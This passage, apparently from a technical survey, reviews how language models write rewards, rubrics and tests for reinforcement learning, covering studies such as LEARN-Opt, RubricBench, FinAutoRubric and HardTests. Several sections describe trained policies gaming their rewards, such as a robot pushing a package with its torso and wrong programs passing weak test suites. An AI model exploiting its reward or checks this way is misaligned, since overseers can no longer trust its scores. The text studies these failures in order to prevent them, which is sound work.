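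Cardenoso and Caarls ran the search ten times on each of five tasks with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. They then retrained policies on each final reward with new random seeds and scored the policies on human-written metrics. They also tested a variant that used those same metrics during the search. Results are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Task and measure | Original hand-written reward | Own metrics, average run | Own metrics, best run | Human metrics, average run |
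|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.30 ± 2.50 | 8.07 | 7.01 ± 0.41 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.46 ± 0.52 | 5.42 | 4.53 ± 0.33 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 ± 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.16 ± 0.22 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 ± 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 ± 1.2 | 3.40 | 6.88 ± 3.4 |

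The average run did worse than the hand-written reward on all five tasks, but the best of ten runs did better on four. Cardenoso and Caarls also ran Eureka with the same small model and the human metrics, and its average was below the hand-written reward on every task too. The lack of those metrics therefore can't be the only reason for the weak averages.

For the ant and the quadcopter, human metrics made the search far more consistent and brought its average close to the hand-written reward's. They made little difference for the humanoid and the cabinet, and pole-balancing results were worse and more variable with them. A human metric therefore seems to protect against bad runs on some tasks, but it doesn't help when all the candidates in a search are poor.

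Cardenoso and Caarls describe LEARN-Opt as fully autonomous and recommend running it several times and keeping the best result. But they used the human-written metrics to identify the best of the ten runs. A user without such metrics would have to pick a run some other way, and could expect only the average result from picking at random. Cardenoso and Caarls also chose the number of analysers by checking, on three of the five tasks, how often the vote matched the choice based on the human-written metrics.

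People also wrote the descriptions, partly from the simulator's source code, and these contain much of the answer. The pole-balancing description states that the pole is upright when its angle is zero, and the human metric is the squared difference between the pole's angle and zero. The ant's goal is to "run forward as fast as possible", which nearly states its metric. A goal like "good sportsmanship" is harder to turn into a formula, and LEARN-Opt has no results on goals of that kind.

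### Newer searches with a model as judge

More recent systems have the judging model explain what went wrong. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, watches the trained policy, and gives each subtask a score with an explanation. It then revises the subtasks and the reward code. In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package and push it to a target with both hands. After two rounds, the robot always delivered the package, but it did so by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 identified the problem and changed the code so that moving the package earned reward only when both hands were touching it.

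On four humanoid tasks, the resulting policies scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instruction, against 0.47 for Eureka, though their success rate was slightly lower. Eureka received only numbers, and its robot sometimes threw the package. The instruction-following scores came from GPT-4.1, so they show agreement between two models from the same company rather than agreement with people. They should be read with caution, because the video panel of Sadikoglu and colleagues gave high ratings to badly coordinated trots. *CoRe* (2026) also depends on a model's judgement, since it uses preference labels from a vision-language model to steer the search.

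*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) has the most direct test of what a metric adds to the search. The researchers compared eight search methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Two of the methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, differ only in how they rank policies. ERA-S uses the benchmark's own reward or success signal, while ERA-U uses Claude's rating of video frames and state data. Both keep the previous best policy unless a new one beats it, a safeguard that the Gran Turismo search didn't have.

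ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, ahead of Eureka and other methods that had access to the benchmark's signal. Excluding one task on which every method got full marks, ERA-S had the highest average on nine tasks and ERA-U on three, and they tied on one. The metric still helps, but removing it reduced performance much less than removing the human comments did in Gran Turismo. These results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the models are far apart in age. None of these newer studies adds a person's comments to the search, so it is unknown how much a person would still improve it.

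The researchers also relied on a metric to design ERA-U itself. They tried 24 configurations and used the benchmark to check how often the resulting policies succeeded on four of the tasks. The ranking held when they left those tasks out, so they hadn't merely tuned the method to them. But a team facing a new kind of task without a benchmark couldn't design a search this way.

Claude was also a less accurate judge of better policies. Its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice its error on weaker ones, while the error of two human raters stayed near 0.23 throughout. The ranking therefore becomes less reliable as the search finds better policies, which may limit how much the search can improve them. Claude also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people discovered this only when they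 watched the videos.

A human-written metric can also give high scores to unnatural behaviour. The two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, watched 67 clips of humanoid robots that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of the policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much. Ranking policies by this reward therefore provides no basis for rejecting either of them.

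## Can a language model be the judge and write its own criteria?

In the last section's searches, a model judge chose between trained policies, but the reward that trained each policy was still code. Nobody can write such code for qualities like tact or sound medical advice, so the reward for those has to be the judge's verdict. Current models judge fairly well when given good criteria, but they are much worse at working out which criteria matter, often because that depends on information missing from the task description.

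### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest approach is to have the judge read the task and the attempt and give a score, say from 1 to 20. These scores are coarse. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Under GRPO, a group of attempts with identical scores provides no training signal.

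Their remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the language model assigns to each before it writes one. Suppose that for attempt A it puts 60% on 14 and 40% on 15, and for attempt B 90% on 14 and 10% on 15. An ordinary judge writes 14 for both, but the averages are 14.4 and 14.1, so A ranks higher.

A judge can also read two attempts and pick the better one. Developers often train a reward model on many such choices, so that it can later score new outputs one at a time. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model from the Gran Turismo study, with the reward model's scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$ for two outputs on a task $x$ in place of $b_i$ and $b_j$. The same formula can be written as

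$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average loss, $-\log P$, over them. If the reward model gives two outputs scores of 2 and 1, it predicts that the first will be chosen with probability 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the recorded choice was the first output and 1.31 if it was the second. In the second case, training lowers the first output's score and raises the second's.

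With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion separately and adds up the points. If criterion $k$ is worth $w_k$ points, and $c_k$ is 1 when the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Take the agent that refunded Mei's water bottle without asking her to confirm.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the customer to confirm before making the return | 5 | No |
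| Returns only the water bottle, to the credit card | 3 | Yes |
| States the amount of the refund | 1 | Yes |
| Stays polite | 1 | Yes |

The attempt earns 5 of 10 points, a score of 0.5. Without the row about confirmation, it would earn 5 of 5, even though the judge marked every remaining criterion correctly. So a wrong score can come from a judge that misapplies a criterion or from a list that omits the criterion that mattered. Anyone can read the list, though, which helps when a policy in training starts to exploit it.

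### From human labels to model judges

Reward models for chatbots first learned from people, who compared pairs of replies. Human labels are expensive, and in late 2022 Anthropic replaced some of them in a method called Constitutional AI. A language model read two replies and chose the one that better followed a written principle, and a reward model learned from those choices. People still wrote the principles and supplied the labels for helpfulness.

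*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to provide each reward instead of a trained reward model. In one task, an agent called Alice learned to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The user wanted Alice to be "versatile", which is hard to define in code, so the user gave an example of a versatile negotiation and explained that it counted because Alice had suggested different proposals. After each training episode, a program converted the negotiation to text and asked GPT-3 whether Alice had been versatile. Alice received a reward of 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no.

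Kwon and colleagues also tried the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. One labelled example with an explanation was enough for GPT-3 to reward the responder accurately. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by 32% on average. A person had written the explanation, which worked much like a one-line rubric. For well-known concepts such as Pareto-optimality (no player can do better without another doing worse), they gave GPT-3 only a description.

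Many current reward models are *generative*, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a score or preference. Others return only a number. Kwok and colleagues call their system a verifier, but it is a judge in the sense used here because it reads attempts without running any checks on them.

They also measured how much extra computation improves a judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts at the same Terminal-Bench task, one successful and one failed. The share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 73.1% to 77.5% when it averaged over the 20 most likely scores instead of using only the top one, as an ordinary judge does. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised the share from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone.

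The scores also worked as a training reward. With them, a robot policy learned about 1.8 times as efficiently as with a reward for success alone. For a language model on maths problems, where a program can already check the answers, the figure was only about 1.1 times.

In all of these tests, the prompt already contained criteria for the domain, so the gains are in how well a judge applies criteria. The tests don't show whether it could have chosen those criteria itself.

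### RubricBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, separated the two abilities. Their benchmark, from March 2026, contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each with an instruction and a human label for the better response. The pairs cover general chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues took them from existing datasets and kept only hard ones. A pair qualified if it met at least one of these conditions:

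- The instruction combined several requirements, some of them unstated.
- The worse response looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had tidier formatting or sounded more confident.
- Judge models' reasoning about the pair contained at least two distinct errors.

A team of nine experts then produced a rubric for every instruction, usually four to six yes-or-no questions. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. The annotators wrote the questions without seeing the responses, so they couldn't tailor a question to the winner. They also included requirements that the instruction only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

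Each judge model chose between the responses under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often its choice matched the human label.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
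| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubric, while the other six models gained between 1.6 and 6.5. In every model family, replacing the model's rubric with the human one added another 22 to 28 points, about 26 on average. GPT-4o-mini was by far the weakest judge with its own rubric, but with a human rubric it did better than any of the other models did with their own.

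Six dedicated reward models, some of them generative, scored between 45% and 51%, about what guessing would give.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the faults in the models' rubrics by comparing them with the human ones. *Rubric recall* is the share of human criteria that at least one of the model's criteria matches. The *hallucination rate* is the share of the model's criteria that match no human criterion. Suppose the human rubric has 5 criteria and the model's has 15. If 4 of the model's criteria match 2 of the human ones and the other 11 match none, recall is 2/5, or 40%, and the hallucination rate is 11/15, or 73%.

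The real figures were close to that. Across five ways of prompting for a rubric, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%. CheckEval, which had the best recall, starts from broad criteria that people chose. RocketEval, which had the shortest lists, had the lowest hallucination rate but matched only 35% of the human criteria.

"Hallucination" is a harsh name for some of these criteria, since a criterion can be reasonable even if no annotator wrote it down. The matching was also strict, because a model counted two criteria as equivalent only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. The model's decisions agreed with experts' on 79% of a sample of 200.

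Some of the missing criteria determined which response scored higher. One user asked for Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB queries "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the response to say so and to state which cases it covered. The model's rubric instead required specific software libraries and a specific design pattern. As a result, a response that falsely claimed to handle everything scored higher than one that acknowledged the problem and handled a subset.

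Extra computation didn't help the models find such criteria. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57%. Rounds of revision changed either model's accuracy by at most a point. Repetition had made Kwok and colleagues' judge more reliable by averaging out random scoring errors, but it can't supply a criterion that the model leaves out every time.

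### What the rubric gap measures

Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the best models struggle to specify valid criteria on their own. The gap is real, but their benchmark probably makes it look larger than it would be on ordinary outputs, because in many of the pairs the worse response looks better. A judge that goes by appearance will then do worse than chance, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did without a rubric. A list of questions about substance helps more on such pairs than on a random sample.

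The human rubrics may also share the labellers' views about what a good response is. For example, one instruction asks for a detailed description of a celebrity's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, and the label favours the response that refused, but the model's rubric checks for the details that the user asked for. Across all the safety pairs, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy was 25% with its own rubric and 91% with the human one. Accuracy far below 50% suggests that the judge consistently applied a different standard from the labellers'. A sentence in the prompt about when a response should refuse might have closed much of the gap.

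In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can learn the labellers' preferences. They gave GPT-OSS-120B pairs of responses with known winners and asked which criteria would tell the two apart. The criteria went into a shared bank, and a training program learned how much each should count and which criteria suit which kinds of instruction. In each round, the model wrote more criteria for the pairs that the bank still got wrong or only just got right. It also wrote tempting but inferior responses to expose further gaps in the bank.

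For a new instruction, the system picks six criteria from the bank before it sees any response. With these criteria, none of which a person wrote, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using rubrics it wrote on the spot and 83.1% using human-written rubrics. A more capable model wasn't enough by itself, since GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with rubrics it wrote itself.

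A language model can phrase criteria about as useful as an expert's if it has evidence about which criteria decide a comparison. The evidence here was 36,591 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences that is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test data. This deals with copied text, but both sets still reflect the same labellers' tastes, so the near-perfect match with human rubrics may not hold for people with different standards. Safety remained the weakest area relative to the human rubrics, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

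Criteria that a model learns from examples also depend on how good the examples are. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes rubrics learned by contrasting human writing in research papers with a model's writing. Under these rubrics, the best human writing scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's, and the weakest only 0.37 points above. The paper concludes that weak human writing would probably not have yielded useful rubrics.

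*RAVEL* (2026), a study of how models write and edit text, also suggests that judges often lack information. It removed parts of a judge's instructions one at a time and measured how well the judge's preferences still matched people's. A high-quality reference text mattered more than the rubric.

A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that a model-written rubric may be worse than no rubric. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, since all seven judges in RubricBench did at least slightly better with their own rubrics, and GPT-5.4's loss in Sun and colleagues' test was under one point. The survey's other warning seems more useful. It cites GER-Eval, which found that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's. Developers who switch the model that writes their rubrics may therefore unintentionally change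 what they reward.

### Rubrics in finance, medicine and agent safety

In specialised fields, a criterion often has to contain a fact. A rubric for an investment question is of little use if it says "states the correct debt ratio" and doesn't give the ratio. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, built a system for writing such rubrics, which they published in September 2026. (This is a different Lee from the one behind the Reward Design Agent.)

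Experts write general guidance on what counts as evidence, how to calculate and how to allocate points. Models use the guidance to draft criteria for 200 recurring types of task, and experts screen the list. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol then searches the web, runs calculations and writes a rubric with expected values. Claude Opus 5 reopens every source and recomputes every value. A program rejects rubrics that break the rules, for example by citing a source from after the cutoff date, and sends those that keep failing to a person.

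Lee and colleagues compared the generated rubrics with ones that experts had written or checked for three finance benchmarks. They measured coverage, the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric also contains with the same expected value.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol in a single call | FinAutoRubric |
|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32.5% | 60.8% |
| FrontierFinance | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 46.4% | 80.8% |

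If a criterion counts as a match when it checks the same requirement as an expert's, even if the value differs, five simpler methods cover between 47% and 95% of the experts' criteria. Two of them cover more than FinAutoRubric on all three benchmarks. So in finance, models can already identify most of what an expert would check, but their criteria often lack the right answer to check against. Covering more criteria isn't enough either, since Qworld, one of those two methods, agreed least with the experts' ranking of responses on every benchmark.

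Extra computation did help here. Without the reviews, coverage on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 41.9%. The reviews probably helped because the reviewer looked things up, whereas the models in RubricBench drafted more criteria from the same instruction.

Three in-house analysts also compared the generated rubrics with the expert ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which. They said they would rather grade with the generated rubric in 107 of 135 verdicts and the expert one in 21; the other 7 were ties. All three preferred the generated rubrics overall.

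The result is striking, but I have some reservations. The two kinds of rubric used different point formats, so an analyst could have learned to recognise a style. One analyst used an AI assistant to draft the written reasons, though not to make the choices. An analyst's preference for a rubric also doesn't show that it leads to correct grades. On ten finance tasks with human-graded responses, FinAutoRubric agreed with the human graders more often than any other method, but the lead was small enough to be due to chance. Its rubrics also depend on the experts' guidance throughout, and Lee and colleagues did not test them as training rewards.

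In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also asked people to rate rubrics. For 240 answers to reasoning questions, raters gave model-written rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.33 for a fixed checklist, and 4.24 against 4.03 for coverage. A rubric written for a particular answer therefore seems better than a generic list. The comparison doesn't include rubrics that experts wrote for the same answers, which would have been a harder test.

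Results in medicine are less favourable, though they come from a much smaller model. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write zero-shot rubrics for questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians wrote the criteria. By an automatic measure of similarity, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no close match among the model's, and the same share of the model's criteria had none among the physicians'.

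In one conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric gives points for telling her that the staff can arrange a transfer and for explaining what to do if the umbilical cord slips out first. It deducts points for suggesting manoeuvres that a person in labour could never perform on herself. The model's criteria are mostly general and concern urgency and emergency services.

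The model also wrongly gave negative points to five of its ten criteria, even though they describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. The judge adds up the points for every criterion that a response meets, so a response that met all ten would get 17 − 17 = 0. Mistakes like this may help explain why physicians' responses averaged −0.04 under the zero-shot rubrics, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics.

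Dhole and Agichtein then showed the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. The share of missed criteria fell to 41% and the share of unmatched ones to 42%, although more of the criteria repeated each other. The correlation between scores under the model's rubrics and scores under the physicians' rose from 0.43 to 0.55, compared with 0.46 after fine-tuning the model on physicians' rubrics. Both improvements came from criteria that physicians had already written.

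In agent safety, *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on model-written rubrics. GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric for each of 2,353 tasks, following a template with four parts: which tools the agent uses, what it enters into them, what it tells the user and how helpful it is. A program can check nearly all the criteria, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool, and a model judges only whether the agent refused.

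Training Qwen3-8B on these rubrics cut its average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simpler reward, based on refusals and permitted tools, cut it to 24.2%. The policy's score for ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%.

People also revised GPT-5.1's rubrics for 200 of the tasks. They corrected criteria that were ambiguous, too lenient or inconsistent with the environment, and the revised rubrics were mostly stricter. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores under the original and revised rubrics differed by 0.115 on average, about as much as scores under two separate GPT-5.1 drafts for the same task (0.120). Loye and colleagues take this as support for using the model's rubrics at scale.

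The comparison favours GPT-5.1 more than it appears to, because the revised rubrics began as GPT-5.1's own drafts and were bound to stay fairly close to them. The two kinds of difference also affect training differently. Random variation between drafts makes some tasks too strict and others too lenient, which partly cancels out over a training set, whereas leniency that people repeatedly have to correct pushes the policy in one direction. Still, the trained policy became much safer without those corrections, perhaps because the template already specified what kinds of things to check.

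### Choosing criteria and applying them

The most direct comparison of a model's ability to judge and its ability to write criteria is a small test in RubricBench. Two people and a Gemini model judged the same 100 pairs, once with the human rubrics and once with rubrics Gemini had written.

| Who applied the rubric | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

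Switching to Gemini's rubric lowered scores by about 30 points, whether people or Gemini applied it. Having Gemini apply the rubric instead of people lowered scores by 7 to 9 points, though some of that difference could be chance with so few pairs. Gemini was clearly worse here at choosing criteria than at applying them, and people who had to follow its poor list could not make up for it.

Judges also misapply good criteria. One RubricBench rubric required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that both responses failed the NFL requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. Another rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one response lacked it, but chose that response for its better explanation. In both cases the judge let other strengths outweigh a requirement. Loye and colleagues guard against this in their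 reward by marking some criteria as non-negotiable, so that a single violation brings a penalty for that whole part of the rubric.

A few human-written criteria make a large difference. With two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% on RubricBench, compared with 58.0% when it used the full rubrics it wrote itself. With eight human criteria, it reached 85.3%.

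## How often are model-written tests wrong?

When a policy writes code, the grader can run the code instead of asking a judge to read it, so the reward depends on the tests. Language models write fairly accurate tests for programming-contest problems if they have a trusted solution to work from, and much weaker ones if they don't. Human-written tests for real software are also wrong surprisingly often, so they aren't a perfect baseline for judging model-written ones.

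### From tests to a reward

A test for a contest problem has an input and an expected output. The grader runs the policy's program on every input, within a time limit, and compares the results with the expected outputs. The reward is usually 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise.

For a bug fix in an existing project, the tests are small programs that call the project's code. Some fail before the fix and must pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing. The policy sees the bug report but not the tests.

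A model can help to write a suite for a contest problem in three ways, and each has its own weakness:

- It can write the inputs out in full, and sometimes the outputs too. These inputs tend to be small, and the outputs may be wrong because the model works them out without running anything.
- It can write a program that generates inputs, which can then be as large as the problem allows. Random inputs may still miss the special cases that matter, and a faulty generator may break the problem's own rules.
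- It can write a reference solution, which supplies the expected outputs. If the solution has a bug, the suite rejects correct programs and accepts programs with the same bug.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the first two methods fail. Up to 100,000 squares stand in a row, each with a height. Starting anywhere, you may keep stepping right as long as the next square is no higher, and the program must find the longest walk. A good program reads the row once. A language model wrote one that tries a walk from every square, which gives the right answer but can take far too long.

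Tests that a model wrote out by hand were too small to show that the program can be too slow. Random rows of up to 100,000 squares didn't show it either, because walks in a random row end after a step or two. The program runs out of time only on a row that descends all the way, which takes about five billion steps.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In another problem, programs must divide one number by another, with an answer accurate to within 0.001. An older suite rejected a correct program that printed ten decimal places because the grader compared its output with the expected output character by character.

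### What a 5% error rate does to the reward

The *false-positive rate*, $\alpha$, is the share of wrong attempts that the tests accept. The *false-negative rate*, $\beta$, is the share of correct attempts that they reject. If a share $p$ of the policy's attempts are correct, the share of rewarded attempts that are correct is

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

Suppose the policy solves 10% of tasks, and the tests reject 5% of correct attempts and accept 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 900 are wrong. The tests accept 95 of the correct attempts and 45 of the wrong ones. About 32% of the 140 rewarded attempts are therefore wrong, although the tests judge 95% of all attempts correctly.

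The balance shifts as the policy improves, even if the tests stay the same:

| Tasks the policy solves | Rewarded attempts that are wrong | Rejected attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |

False positives therefore cause most of the harm on hard tasks and early in training, while false negatives matter more once the policy usually succeeds. At a 10% success rate, doubling the false-positive rate raises the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong from 32% to 49%, but doubling the false-negative rate raises it only to 33%.

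The formula treats the error rates as fixed, but a better policy may make subtler mistakes that pass the tests more often. The errors are also systematic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time the policy writes it, so repeated attempts don't average the error out. MBPP, a popular set of short Python exercises, has only about three tests per task, so many wrong programs could pass. MBPP+, an automatically generated extension, has about 105 per task.

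### HardTests

He et al. used GPT-4o to write tests for 26,600 contest problems, a collection called HardTests. For each problem, GPT-4o first writes up to ten small inputs directly, then writes a program that generates random valid inputs. If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", it writes a generator for each category instead, because random inputs might nearly all lead to "no", and a program that always prints "no" would then pass.

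GPT-4o creates the last kind of input by describing flawed programs that someone might write, working out where they would fail, and writing generators for those cases. This step produced the descending row of squares. GPT-4o also writes a program to discard inputs that break the problem's rules. For the quarter of problems where matching text isn't enough, it writes a special comparison function. The whole process cost about $0.23 per problem.

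The expected outputs come from human-written solutions. The system runs up to eight of them on the inputs and keeps outputs on which two solutions agree, provided those two agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

To evaluate the tests, He and colleagues had three language models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems and took the correct verdicts from the contest sites. They measured *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are correct (68% in the worked example), and *recall*, the share of correct programs that the tests accept, which is $1-\beta$. The table shows averages across difficulty levels for the weakest and strongest of the three models. It also includes TACO and CodeContests, earlier collections whose inputs come from a language model and from altering existing inputs, respectively.

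| Tests | Precision, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Recall | Precision, GPT-4o | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61% | 79% | 88% | 75% |
| CodeContests | 52% | 86% | 85% | 89% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42% | 92% | 81% | 98% |
| HardTests, with random generators added | 65% | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| HardTests, complete | 79% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

Directly written inputs were the weakest. Generators added 22 points of precision on the smaller model's programs, and the inputs aimed at flawed programs added another 15, with almost no loss of recall. The same tests had higher precision on the stronger model's programs, as the formula predicts. On the hardest problems, the complete suite's precision on the smaller model's programs was only 56%, though still higher than TACO's 18%.

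Part of the advantage comes from catching slow programs. Among the language models' incorrect programs, 30% failed by timing out, compared with 15% of people's. On human-written programs, HardTests had slightly lower precision than TACO (79% against 81%) but much higher recall. In one case, large inputs made a correct program time out.

The averages may exaggerate the differences between suites, because for Codeforces problems, He and colleagues obtained official verdicts for half the programs on which the suites disagreed but only 5% of those on which the suites agreed. For AtCoder problems, they ran the official tests themselves, and HardTests still had higher precision than TACO on the smaller model's programs (85% against 71%).

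GPT-4o is now an old model. When He et al. replaced it with Claude 4 Sonnet, precision on the hardest AtCoder problems rose from 84% to 93%.

### Without a trusted solution

Newly invented problems don't come with human solutions. He et al. tried to do without them by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a slow solution that checks every possibility, which is often much easier than writing a fast one. The slow solution supplied the expected outputs for ten small but tricky inputs. An eleventh test used the largest input the problem allows. The slow solution was too slow to produce an answer for that input, so a program only had to finish in time to pass.

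They compared this with the method from AceCoder, in which the same model writes 20 inputs together with their outputs. A second model then solves the problem, and any test that its solution fails is thrown out. On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, the results were:

| Method | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| AceCoder | 32.5% | 2.6% |
| Slow reference solution | 17.7% | 2.2% |

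If a policy solves 10% of problems, a false-positive rate of 17.7% means that about 62% of rewarded attempts would be wrong, compared with 75% for AceCoder's tests. If the policy solves half the problems, the figures fall to 15% and 25%. Even the better method is therefore a poor source of reward for problems the policy rarely solves.

AceCoder's tests were weak mainly because they were small. One problem allows up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, but none of its tests had more than five of either. Larger tests are more likely to contain wrong outputs, so the filter tends to remove them.

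Agents' tasks are harder to check, because the result may be a changed database or a directory of files. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had the model GLM-5.2 write a verifier for each task from the task statement and the starting state, with no reference solution and no attempts at the task to test the verifier on. The model also got a list of what the verifier can observe, a searchable library of rules from fields such as finance and airline bookings, and nine principles for writing fair checks. The rules are meant to catch requirements that the task leaves unstated, such as asking the customer to confirm before a refund.

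The researchers measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A verifier that gave no verdict counted as wrong.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 in a standard coding tool | With Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |
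| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.34 | 0.47 |

These results may overstate how well the verifiers work, since many of the attempts they judged were simple variations on a correct answer. For bug fixes, the attempts were the correct patch, an empty patch, and the correct patch with one of its added lines removed. A policy in training would make more varied mistakes. Terminal-Bench and TB-Science are probably fairer tests of Veritas, because its developers added them only after designing its three kinds of help.

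When the verifiers ran at all, they mostly erred by rejecting correct work, whereas the contest tests mostly erred by accepting wrong programs. A contest problem specifies which outputs are correct, but a request to an agent can usually be met in several ways, and a verifier may accept only one of them.

### Tests built from faulty programs

HardTests prompts a model to imagine flawed programs. RobustTests, the system Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) present in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, writes the flawed programs first and uses them as targets. This is a different team from the one behind Veritas.

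1. A language model writes many faulty programs for a problem. The system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, and only one program for each pattern of passes and failures.
2. The model sees these programs in batches and writes tests that should break at least one of them.
3. A checking program discards inputs that break the problem's rules, and a trusted solution computes the outputs.
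4. The system runs each test on all the faulty programs and drops tests that break none.
5. It groups the remaining tests by which programs they break and picks some from every group, so that the final suite doesn't contain 50 versions of the same test.

The final suites have about 200 tests per problem, roughly twice as many as the original collection. Zhang and colleagues evaluated them mainly by training Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems. The model scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, when trained with RobustTests, compared with 65.4% with the original tests and 65.3% with tests made by the HardTests method. Some of the gain came from a reward that also gave a little credit for passing part of a suite, but most came from the tests, since the model scored 67.8% without that credit.

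A suite built this way still depends on a trusted solution, and it covers only the kinds of mistake the model generated. A policy late in training may make different ones.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Developers can also look for mistakes in a verifier directly by *fuzzing*, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many strange inputs to see which ones break it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for final answers in arithmetic, tool calls in JSON (a standard text format for data) and short Python functions.

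Ray wrote two versions of each verifier, one deliberately buggy and one strict. A program then altered answers in ways that should fool a careless verifier, such as mentioning the right number and then giving a different final answer. Any answer that the buggy version accepted and the strict one rejected pointed to a missing check. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong functions, while the strict ones accepted none.

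These rates don't show how often real verifiers are wrong, because Ray planted the bugs and chose alterations to match them. The experiment is more useful for showing which checks matter. Adding them one at a time to the tool-call verifier reduced the number of wrong calls it accepted, out of 500:

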